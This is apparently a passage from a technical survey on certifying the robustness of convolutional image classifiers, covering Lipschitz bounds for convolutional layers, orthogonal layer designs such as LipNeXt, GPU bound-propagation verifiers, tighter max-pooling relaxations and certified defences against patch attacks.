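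They tested the bound on 17 convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. In the first layer, the four candidates ranged from 28.9 to 77.3, and the exact norm was 15.9. In the other 16 layers, the best candidate was at most 1.55 times the exact norm. Computing the bound took about 0.03 seconds per layer, compared with 1 to 16 seconds for the Fourier route with power iteration. This speed is useful in training, which repeats the calculation after every update. For a final certificate, the exact norms are worth the extra computing time, because the bound's overestimates multiply to a factor of about 60 over all 17 layers.

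### Zero padding, strides and pooling

Most networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them around, so the norm computed with circular padding can be smaller than the layer's actual norm. For example, on a signal of three values, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) has a norm of 3 with circular padding and about 3.41 with zero padding. This kernel amplifies alternating signals the most, and a signal of three values cannot keep alternating when its ends are joined.

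One safe remedy is to add k − 1 zeros to the signal, where k is the kernel width, and treat the longer signal as circular. The outputs of this circular layer include those of the zero-padded layer, so the zero-padded layer's norm cannot be larger. Delattre and colleagues also give a bound that needs no Fourier transform. For a single channel, its first step convolves the kernel with its mirror image, adds up the absolute values and takes the square root. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) gives (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), whose absolute values add up to 16, so the bound is 4. It holds for zero padding at any image size, and further steps can tighten it.

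A stride greater than 1 discards some outputs, so the norm at stride 1 is still an upper bound, though often a loose one. At stride 2, the kernel (1, 2, 1) has a norm of √8 ≈ 2.83. Each value now appears in at most two windows, and the reuse-count bound falls to √12 ≈ 3.46, which is better than the stride-1 norm of 4. In two dimensions, with a k-by-k kernel, a stride of s and a padded image of side n, the count is

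m = ⌈min(k, n − k + 1)/s⌉²,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For an exact answer, one can treat each s-by-s block of pixels as a single position with s² times as many channels. The layer then has stride 1, and the Fourier route applies.

The same count works for pooling layers, which summarise each window by its maximum or average. Taking a maximum has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so max-pooling with separate windows also has a constant of 1. When 3-by-3 windows have a stride of 2, they overlap and a pixel can lie in four of them, which raises the constant to √4 = 2. Changing one bright pixel that is the maximum of all four windows attains this bound. Averaging over a k-by-k window divides the constant by k, so average pooling with the same 3-by-3 windows has a constant of at most 2/3.

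### Why exact layer norms still give a loose product

The exact norms of the 17 ResNet-18 layers multiply to about 2 × 10¹⁴, so exact layer norms alone do not produce a useful L. This product leaves out the network's normalisation layers and shortcut connections.

The product assumes that each layer receives exactly the kind of change that it amplifies most. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the gradient of a network as

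W_ℓ D_ℓ W_{ℓ−1} … D₁ W₀,

where the W's are the layers' matrices. For ReLU networks, each D is a diagonal matrix of switches, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying the norms of the W's ignores how their directions fit together.

Suppose a network convolves a circular signal, whose length is a multiple of four, with the kernel (1, 2, 1), applies a ReLU, and then convolves the result with (−1, 2, −1). Both kernels have norm 4, so the product of their norms is 16. But the first kernel amplifies constant signals most and removes alternating ones, while the second does the opposite. If every ReLU is active, the two kernels combine into (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1), which also has norm 4.

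The ReLU can undo some of this cancellation. If every second unit were off, a constant change of 1 would become 4, 0, 4, 0, … after the ReLU and 8, −8, 8, −8, … after the second kernel. The largest gain over all on/off patterns is therefore at least 8. Trying every pattern to find it takes time exponential in the number of units. For one hidden layer, a bound due to Combettes and Pesquet averages the norm of the combined kernel and the product of the separate norms, which here gives (4 + 16)/2 = 10. With ℓ hidden layers, the bound has 2^ℓ terms. Pintore and Després extend it to other norms.

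### Semidefinite programs that treat layers jointly

LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounds the whole network at once. If the input to a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the program looks for the smallest ρ, together with a weight λ ≥ 0 for each unit, such that

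‖change in output‖² + 2 Σ λ b(a − b) ≤ ρ ‖change in input‖²

for every change in the input and every choice of the b's. The sum is never negative for a real ReLU, so √ρ is an upper bound on L. Deeper networks add the units of every layer to the same sum.

In the two-kernel example, the best choice is λ = 8 for every unit, which gives ρ = 64 and a bound of 8, half the product bound. No method that lets the switches vary freely can give a smaller bound, because the amplification reaches 8 when every second unit is off.

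Like semidefinite relaxation, the program needs a matrix row for every unit. A single layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 units, far too many for a standard solver. Using one λ per layer reduces the number of unknowns but not the size of the matrix.

Fazlyab and colleagues also propose a more accurate version with extra terms for pairs of units, but it is unsound. The extra terms assume that the difference between two units' outputs obeys the same rule as a single unit. Suppose one ReLU's input moves from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0. The difference between the inputs stays the same, but the difference between the outputs changes by 1 because only the first output changes. The rule would then require 1 · (0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. Certification with LipSDP should therefore use the version with one weight per unit or per layer.

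Weight sharing makes the program much smaller for one-dimensional convolutions. In *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a convolution as a system that reads the signal one step at a time and stores the last few inputs. The condition for a layer then involves only these stored inputs and the channels at one position. With a kernel of width 3 and 64 channels, the condition's matrix has 256 rows for a signal of any length. A further matrix links each layer to the next, so the method still bounds the network as a whole instead of multiplying the norms of separate layers.

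Pauli and colleagues build these conditions into the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network without violating them. They applied the method to heart-rhythm recordings and left images to future work. The Sandwich layer, an earlier construction by Wang and Manchester, satisfies similar joint conditions for images by working in the Fourier domain, but only for a fixed image size.

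### Convolutional layers built to have constant 1

Someone who controls the training can make the simple product useful. The margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues reduced the estimated factor by which the computed L is too large from 39.9 to 1.42. Many later networks fix the constant of every layer at 1, so the product is also 1 and a single run of the network gives the certified radius, M/√2.

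The layers should ideally be orthogonal, which means that they preserve the length of every vector. A layer that stretches one direction by 1 and shrinks the others also has a constant of 1, but it weakens most signals, and over many layers the margins become small. Several constructions turn freely trainable weights into a layer with the required constant:

- **Rescaling.** Spectral normalisation divides a kernel by its norm. AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, scales each input channel separately, using absolute sums from the kernel's convolution with its mirror image.
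- **Exponentials.** If A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, then exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … is orthogonal. SOC, or skew orthogonal convolution, applies the first several terms of this series as repeated convolutions.
- **Fourier methods.** Cayley layers, LOT and BRO make the matrix at each frequency orthogonal. The Cayley transform does this with (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, while BRO uses reflections.
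- **Residual layers.** An ordinary shortcut adds a layer's output to its input, so their constants add up to 2 if both are 1. CPL instead computes x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)/‖W‖². Its gradient has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so its constant is at most 1. SLL replaces the single norm with AOL's scaling.

An older approach, Parseval networks, adds a penalty to the training loss when WᵀW differs from the identity. This only brings the layers close to orthogonal, so a certificate still needs upper bounds on their actual norms.

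| Construction | Extra work in training | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Estimating each norm after every update | None, once the scaled kernel is stored |
| AOL | Convolving each kernel with itself | None, once the scaled kernel is stored |
| SOC | Several convolutions per layer | The same several convolutions |
| Cayley, LOT, BRO | Fourier transforms, and a matrix inverse or square root at each frequency | A forward and an inverse Fourier transform per layer |
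| CPL, SLL | A second convolution per layer, plus the scaling | A second convolution per layer |
| LipNeXt | Up to five matrix multiplications per update of each matrix, and one decomposition per epoch | None |

The Fourier methods need transforms even at inference because their kernels, once made orthogonal, generally cover the whole image. Storing them as ordinary kernels would lose the efficiency of a small window.

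Delattre and colleagues replaced the AOL scaling in a small SLL network with a tighter one based on Gram iteration. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141 rose only from 62.8% to 63.5%, perhaps because the original network had already adapted to its looser bound during training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also enlarge the margins by adding √2 · r · L to the score of every wrong class during training, where r is the desired radius. The loss is then low only if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than this amount. Later networks use variations on this idea.

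### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use no learned convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They note that a single-channel circular convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This holds for a k-by-k kernel when the image's side is at least 2k − 1. A length-preserving kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself, but if it had two or more non-zero weights, some shift would line up exactly one pair of them and make the dot product non-zero. So such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

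LipNeXt uses such moves directly. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth of all channels in each of four directions) and mixes them again. It then replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values. The shifts let information spread across the image, as a stack of small convolutions would. Removing them lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

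Training updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the updates are small, two to four terms of the exponential series beyond the identity are usually enough. Rounding and truncation errors accumulate, so training replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant L then depends on the numerical precision of the whole pipeline. If each of the 96 matrices in a 32-block network had a norm of 1.001, L could be as large as 1.10. A certifier should measure the final norms and include any excess over 1 in L.

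### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier constructions. The radii are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 of a level each. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
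|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
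| BRO | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best network depends on the radius. Without generated images, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. The larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 and worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

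Training data can matter more than the choice of construction. With extra images from a diffusion model, seven earlier constructions with 59 to 83 million parameters all reached 76.4% to 78.3% certified accuracy at 36/255. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, measured a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy from doubling the CIFAR-10 training set.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The training times are for one machine with eight H100 processors.

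| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated training images | Minutes per epoch | Certified at 36/255 (clean accuracy) | Certified at 1 (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 37.6% (49.3%) | Not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | Not given | 40.7% (52.3%) | Not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) |
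| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes less time per epoch than a BRONet less than a tenth of its size, because BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. At a radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 8.2 percentage points more of the test images than LiResNet. Its advantage is smaller at a radius of 36/255, where it leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet does.

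## Propagate bounds through the receptive field only

The linear relaxation methods Fast-Lin and CROWN carry a large table of coefficients backwards through the network. The table has a row for each unit being bounded and a column for each unit in the layer the backward pass has reached. In a convolutional network, most of these coefficients can be zero, and a verifier that tracks where the zeros are can skip them.

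### Which coefficients are zero

Suppose a signal passes through two layers with the kernel (1, 2, 1) and a ReLU between them. The second-layer unit at position p is

z(p) = r(p − 1) + 2r(p) + r(p + 1),

where each r is the ReLU of a first-layer unit. Replacing each r by its line and substituting the formula for the first layer leaves a linear function of the input x. If all three slopes are 1, the coefficients of x(p − 2) to x(p + 2) are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. If the middle slope is ½, they are 1, 3, 4, 3, 1. Every other input has a coefficient of exactly zero, whatever the slopes, because no connection leads from it to this unit. Skipping the zeros therefore leaves the bound unchanged.

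The relaxation keeps the locality of a convolution but loses its weight sharing. The kernel is the same at every position, but the slopes vary, so the verifier must compute separate coefficients for each position.

### Dependence sets

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) introduced GPUPoly, a verifier that stores and multiplies only the coefficients inside the receptive field. It uses the relaxation of DeepPoly, an earlier verifier that is as precise as CROWN.

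The first dependence set of a unit contains the units that feed directly into it. In a convolutional layer these are the units in its window, across all channels. The second dependence set is the union of the first dependence sets of those units, and so on back to the image. Each set is a block, and a step back through a layer with filter width f and stride s changes the block's width from W to

W′ = (W − 1)s + f,

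starting from W = 1 for the unit itself.

In a network whose layers each have 32 by 32 positions and 16 channels, joined by 3-by-3 filters with a stride of 1, a unit away from the edges has 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 units in its first dependence set and 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 in its second. A whole layer has 16,384 units, so about 98% of the row for the second set is zero. A full table of these rows for every unit in a layer would hold 268 million coefficients, or about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The blocks hold only 6.6 million coefficients, or 26 megabytes.

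The saving in arithmetic is even larger. The second step back multiplies each of 144 coefficients by the 144 weights connecting its unit to the layer below, which takes 20,736 multiplications. A dense matrix product would take 268 million for the same row.

GPUPoly can compute each block's position from the unit's position and the strides, so it does not need to store an index beside every coefficient. It packs each block into a small dense array, which suits a GPU. If the packed table is still too large for memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in batches. It also stores each coefficient as an interval and rounds outwards, so rounding errors cannot make a certificate unsound. Using intervals doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic.

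The memory saving determined which networks Müller and colleagues could verify. A GPU version of CROWN built on standard libraries ran out of memory on most of their networks, while GPUPoly handled a residual network with 967,000 units on a 16-gigabyte card. The mainstream library *auto_LiRPA*, which computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, later added a memory-efficient GPU method for convolutional layers in October 2020.

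### Residual connections and early stopping

In a residual network, some layers receive inputs from two branches. GPUPoly carries the coefficients back through each branch separately and adds them where the branches meet. The two blocks of coefficients may differ in size, so GPUPoly aligns them before adding. In the two-kernel example, a shortcut that adds x(p) to z(p) changes the coefficients from 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 to 1, 4, 7, 4, 1. Adding coefficients before computing numerical limits preserves any cancellation between the branches.

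GPUPoly also avoids further work on a ReLU once the sign of its input is certain, because tighter bounds on that input would not help. It starts with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and runs the backward calculation only for units whose sign is still uncertain. It rechecks their bounds during the calculation and drops the row of any unit whose sign becomes certain. According to Müller and colleagues, the result is the same as that of the full calculation.

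The savings depend on how the network was trained. The median verification time per image was 397 seconds for an 18-layer residual network trained on attacked images, and 17 milliseconds for the same architecture trained to be provably robust, even though the maximum change was about 16 times larger for the second network. However, the second network classified only 372 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the first. On a few images, early stopping fails and verification takes orders of magnitude longer than the median.

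Much of GPUPoly's speedup over the CPU version of DeepPoly must come from the GPU and early stopping, so these times do not isolate the benefit of convolutional sparsity. On a normally trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, GPUPoly cut the median time from 271 seconds to 0.27, a factor of about 1,000. The factor was still about 900 on a fully connected network, which has no convolutional zeros to skip. The CPU version also skipped zeros, though in a less efficient format.

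### CNN-Cert's explicit bounds

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, wrote the linear bounds themselves as convolutions. Let y(q) be the input to an activation function σ at position q, and let two lines bound the activation between the limits on y:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

Leaving out the channels, a unit in the next layer is z(p) = Σ W(o)σ(y(p + o)) + b, where the sum runs over the offsets o in the window. Choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of each weight, as Fast-Lin does, gives

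z(p) ≤ Σ A(p, o) y(p + o) + B(p),

with

A(p, o) = W⁺(o) α_U(p + o) + W⁻(o) α_L(p + o),

B(p) = b + Σ [W⁺(o) α_U(p + o) β_U(p + o) + W⁻(o) α_L(p + o) β_L(p + o)].

Swapping U and L gives the lower bound. For example, take the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and ReLUs with limits of −2 and 2. Fast-Lin's lines are (y + 2)/2 above and y/2 below, so

z(p) ≤ −y(p − 1)/2 + y(p) − y(p + 1)/2 + 2.

Because y is the output of a convolution, substituting its formula gives a filter wider than A. Combining filters of widths f and g gives one of width f + g − 1. Repeating the two steps carries the bounds back to the image. The bounds on the hidden units depend on the size of the perturbation, so CNN-Cert finds the certified radius by bisection, enlarging the perturbation set when certification succeeds and shrinking it when certification fails.

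Other common layers fit the same scheme. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts values, and a shortcut connection adds 1 to the middle coefficient. Max-pooling is nonlinear, so it needs its own linear bounds.

### The same certificate in less time

Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly with ten test images per network. The main baselines were Fast-Lin, CROWN and a dual linear program. The largest speed-ups were:

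- 17 times over Fast-Lin, on a three-layer digit network;
- 11 times over CROWN, on an eight-layer digit network;
- 366 times over the dual linear program, on a four-layer digit network, where the time fell from 853 seconds to 2.3.

Fast-Lin and CROWN treated each convolution as a dense matrix in these comparisons. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a sparse-matrix version of Fast-Lin, which is a fairer baseline. The table gives their results for Euclidean perturbations on digit networks with 3-by-3 filters.

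| Layers | Filters per layer | Hidden units | CNN-Cert time | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3,380 | 0.06 s | 11.7 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6,260 | 0.25 s | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 8,680 | 0.88 s | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 12,300 | 4.7 s | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 14,560 | 14.1 s | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 58,240 | 423 s | Not given | 0.6 |

On the largest of these networks, CNN-Cert was slower than ordinary sparse matrix multiplication.

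This speed does not make the certificate stronger. With the same lines for each ReLU, CNN-Cert and CROWN both certified a maximum change of 0.0237 on the eight-layer network, but CNN-Cert took 18 seconds and CROWN took 208. CNN-Cert's radii were often 10% to 25% larger than Fast-Lin's when it set the lower line's slope separately for each unit, as CROWN does, but this advantage disappeared when it used Fast-Lin's lines. Both methods also certified radii much smaller than the changes the best attacks needed. On the four-layer network in the table, CNN-Cert certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.18, while the attacks needed changes of length 3.14.

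Saving memory can still lead to more proofs if it makes a tighter method practical to run. On the 18-layer residual network trained on attacked images, GPUPoly proved robustness for 648 of the 823 correctly classified images at a maximum change of 1/500. CROWN-IBP, a less computationally demanding method that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers, proved robustness for none of them.

### Where the saving runs out

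For an image r pixels wide and a network of m layers with n filters of width k, Boopathy and colleagues put CNN-Cert's cost at the order of r²m⁶k⁴n³. The equivalent dense calculation costs r⁶m²n³. The ratio is

(mk/r)⁴,

so the saving disappears as depth times filter width approaches the width of the image. On 28-pixel digits with 3-by-3 filters, the ratio is about 0.01 for three layers and 0.54 for eight. Constant factors are missing from this estimate, but it matches the downward trend in the table.

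Once the receptive field covers the whole image, a unit's row has no zeros left, so there is no memory saving. Some of the saving in arithmetic can remain because the filters are small. In the example with 16 channels, one step back for a full row takes 16,384 × 144 multiplications, or about 2.4 million, which is over 100 times fewer than a dense product. GPUPoly keeps this saving in arithmetic.

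Larger strides widen the receptive field faster but also leave fewer units to bound. After four 3-by-3 layers with a stride of 2, the field is 31 pixels wide, which nearly covers a CIFAR-10 image. The fourth layer has only 2 by 2 positions, so it adds few of these wide rows.

A unit in a fully connected layer has a full row from the first step. The final layer of a ten-class network adds only nine such rows, one for each rival class, but a hidden dense layer of 512 units adds 512. In networks designed to keep the receptive field small, the saving lasts for many more steps.

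### Better lines for smooth activations

Tighter certificates require better relaxations. For networks with tanh activations, Boopathy and colleagues replaced CROWN's linear bounds on the activation with more accurate ones and certified radii up to 260% larger than CROWN's.

The pair of lines that encloses the smallest area around the activation's curve does not always give the largest certified radius. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) compares VeriNet, which minimises this area, with DeepCert, which does not. On a six-layer digit network with sigmoid activations, VeriNet certified a maximum change of 0.030 and DeepCert 0.036. The paper's method, Ti-Lin, draws one of the lines as a tangent at the value the unit takes on the clean image, wherever that line is valid. It certified larger radii than both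 in about 97% of the paper's tests.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that finding the best lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem. The paper's two efficient approximations raised certified radii by up to 251%.

### Tighter bounds for max-pooling

Max-pooling can lower a network's certified robustness without making the network easier to attack. Boopathy and colleagues certified LeNet, a small digit classifier, against input changes of up to 0.012, and a version without pooling against changes of up to 0.027. But the attacks needed a larger change to fool the network with pooling (0.17) than the one without (0.12). This suggests that much of the difference in the certified bounds comes from the relaxation.

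Suppose a pooling window contains four values, each between 0 and 1. CNN-Cert's upper bound on the maximum is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4 + 0.75,

which reaches 1.75 when all four values are 1, although the true maximum is then 1. A later version of Ti-Lin, which Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, uses the constant 1 here. In general its upper bound is a linear function of at most two of the inputs, chosen from the limits on each one. Its lower bound is simply the input with the highest midpoint.

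They proved that no other linear bounds leave less volume around the maximum. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the best upper bound is the lowest there. Any valid upper bound must be at least as high as the true maximum at two opposite corners, and its value at the centre is the average of its values at those corners. In the example, the maximum is 1 at both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Any valid upper bound must therefore be at least 1 at the centre, and Ti-Lin's constant bound is exactly 1.

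Xiao and colleagues put these bounds into DeepPoly and compared this version with the original and with 3DCertify, which uses a slower method for max-pooling. The table shows results for three of their networks.

| Network with max-pooling | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers | 38.4% (30 s) | 70.7% (77 s) | 77.8% (42 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 13.8% (115 s) | 34.5% (108 s) | 37.9% (96 s) |
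| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 85.7% (58 s) | 85.7% (116 s) | 85.7% (55 s) |

The percentages are certified accuracies, with the average time in brackets. The gain ranges from 0 to 39 percentage points, so a better pooling bound helps only where pooling makes the proof fail.

Minimising the volume for max-pooling alone is not always best when a ReLU comes just before it. MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), gives the tightest upper bound for the two operations together if the verifier uses a single upper line for the ReLU. It raised certified radii by up to 111% over earlier tools. Xiao and colleagues point out that their own bound is tighter once branch and bound has fixed the sign of the ReLU's input. *CAPM* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds max-pooling networks through a dual problem. In one setting, it verified 98%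 of cases, compared with 73% for DeepPoly.

### Spending the saving on a tighter relaxation

Sparsity can also make a computationally demanding relaxation practical. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Euclidean perturbations. A linear layer turns a Euclidean ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one, and the paper's method keeps that shape. α-CROWN instead encloses the ellipsoid in a box, which allows many combinations of values that the layer cannot produce. SDP-CROWN, another earlier method, adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, but this is still loose when the true ellipsoid is narrow and tilted.

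Keeping it normally requires a semidefinite condition on a dense matrix built from WᵀΛW, where W is the layer's matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Chiu and colleagues replace this with a stricter condition on the sum of absolute values in each row, which takes less computation to check and is still sound. In a convolutional layer, the entry of WᵀΛW for two inputs can be non-zero only if some filter window contains both. With 3-by-3 filters and 16 input channels, a row has at most 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 non-zero entries, and the GPU computes only those.

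The table shows the share of images verified, with the average time in brackets, for three networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants. β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN. The last column gives an upper limit on the share, obtained from attacks.

| Network and Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | β-CROWN | New method with branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
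| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% (2 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 24% (105 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new method takes about ten times as long as α-CROWN, but it is several times faster than β-CROWN and verifies far more images. Chiu and colleagues apply the tilted shape only to the first layer of these networks. Part of the gain comes from choosing slopes freely, which does not depend on convolution. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where SDP-CROWN was already fairly tight, the gain was only 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

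### Conv-Reluplex and exact verification

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact solver Reluplex to convolutional networks but applies it only to the fully connected layers. The tool runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and stores the resulting features. Reluplex then searches for changes of at most δ per feature that alter the prediction. If it finds them, the tool tries to construct an image that produces the changed features by reversing the pooling and then solving linear constraints to reverse the convolution.

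The proof therefore covers changes to the stored features, not to the pixels. It could be extended to pixels by bounding how much the convolutional layers amplify changes. If the largest change in any feature is at most K times the largest change in any pixel, then changing each pixel by at most δ/K changes each feature by at most δ. Xu and colleagues do not compute K.

The counterexamples need checking too. Some altered features match no image, and the tool discards those for which the constraints have no solution. The step that reverses max-pooling can only lower values, so it cannot reproduce a counterexample that requires a larger feature value. The constraints also don't keep the constructed image close to the original.

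The experiments used a digit classifier with just over 4,000 ReLUs and 95% accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no counterexample at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 it found features that the network classified as a 5. Xu and colleagues consider networks trained on ImageNet too large for the method. For an exact proof about pixels, a branch-and-bound verifier such as α,β-CROWN is the better choice because it also covers the convolutional layers.

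## Limit the receptive field when an attack is local or the outputs are many

Skipping the coefficients outside a receptive field makes bound propagation faster but leaves the certificate unchanged. Using a network with small receptive fields can make the certificate stronger when the attacker controls only one small region of the image, or when the network produces many outputs that each depend mainly on their own part of the image. However, such a network uses less context and classifies clean images less accurately.

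### Counting the features a patch can touch

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one small region of the image and can set its pixels to any values. The usual example is a printed sticker on a road sign. A certificate against patches is therefore given for a patch size and covers every position and content of the patch. A Euclidean certificate is of no use here, because turning a 32-by-32 colour region from black to white is a change of length 55, while general methods certify radii of about 1 or 2 on photographs.

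In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches that covered 3% of each ImageNet photograph, and 99.9% of the network's predictions were wrong. The network's last convolutional layer produces a grid of features, each with a receptive field 483 pixels wide. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so a small patch can affect features all over the grid.

BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that keeps receptive fields small by replacing many of the 3-by-3 kernels with 1-by-1 kernels. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced it to make a network's decisions easier to explain. With receptive fields of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

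Simple counting shows how many BagNet features a patch can touch. Along one axis, a receptive field 17 pixels wide overlaps a 32-pixel patch if it starts at any of 32 + 17 − 1 = 48 positions. With a stride of 8, receptive fields start only at every eighth pixel, so at most 6 of them overlap the patch. In general the number per axis is

⌈(patch width + receptive field − 1) / stride⌉.

The patch can therefore affect 36 (6 by 6) of the 676 features in BagNet's 26-by-26 grid. The other 640 keep their clean values, whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

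### From the count to a certificate

Besides the count, a certificate needs a limit on each feature's influence. An ordinary network averages its features, so one feature with an enormous value can outweigh all the others.

Suppose each feature casts one vote for a class. The patch can switch at most 36 votes from the leading class to a rival, reducing the lead by up to 72, so any lead above 72 certifies the prediction. The guarantee is pointwise and deterministic, and checking it takes one run of the network.

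Clipped BagNet uses scores instead of votes and squashes each one into the range from −1 to 1. A touched feature can then add at most 2 to a rival's lead over the predicted class. The method certifies the image if the predicted class leads by more than 72 among the untouched features.

De-randomized smoothing gives any classifier a small receptive field by showing it one piece of the image at a time. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), each piece is a square block or a column, and the rest of the image is blank. The classifier labels each piece, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Keeping the visible pixels together makes them less likely to include part of an adversarial patch. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block does so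 only 25% of the time.

Ordinary randomized smoothing has to sample noisy copies of an image, but an image has few enough columns for the classifier to run on all of them. A CIFAR-10 image needs 32 classifier runs, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for an earlier method that showed the classifier random pixels. Because the vote count is exact, no sampling error weakens the certificate. Removing that error alone raised certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches from 50.4% to 57.4%. With columns 4 pixels wide, such a patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 columns, so a lead of more than 16 votes is enough to certify the prediction.

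Column smoothing works badly against wide patches. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) tested patches of 24 pixels in different shapes, and a patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high reduced the certified accuracy of column smoothing to almost zero. This patch touches 27 of the 32 columns, so the required lead is 54, which is more than the total number of columns. An attacker has no reason to prefer square patches, so a certificate that covers only square patches may be too weak.

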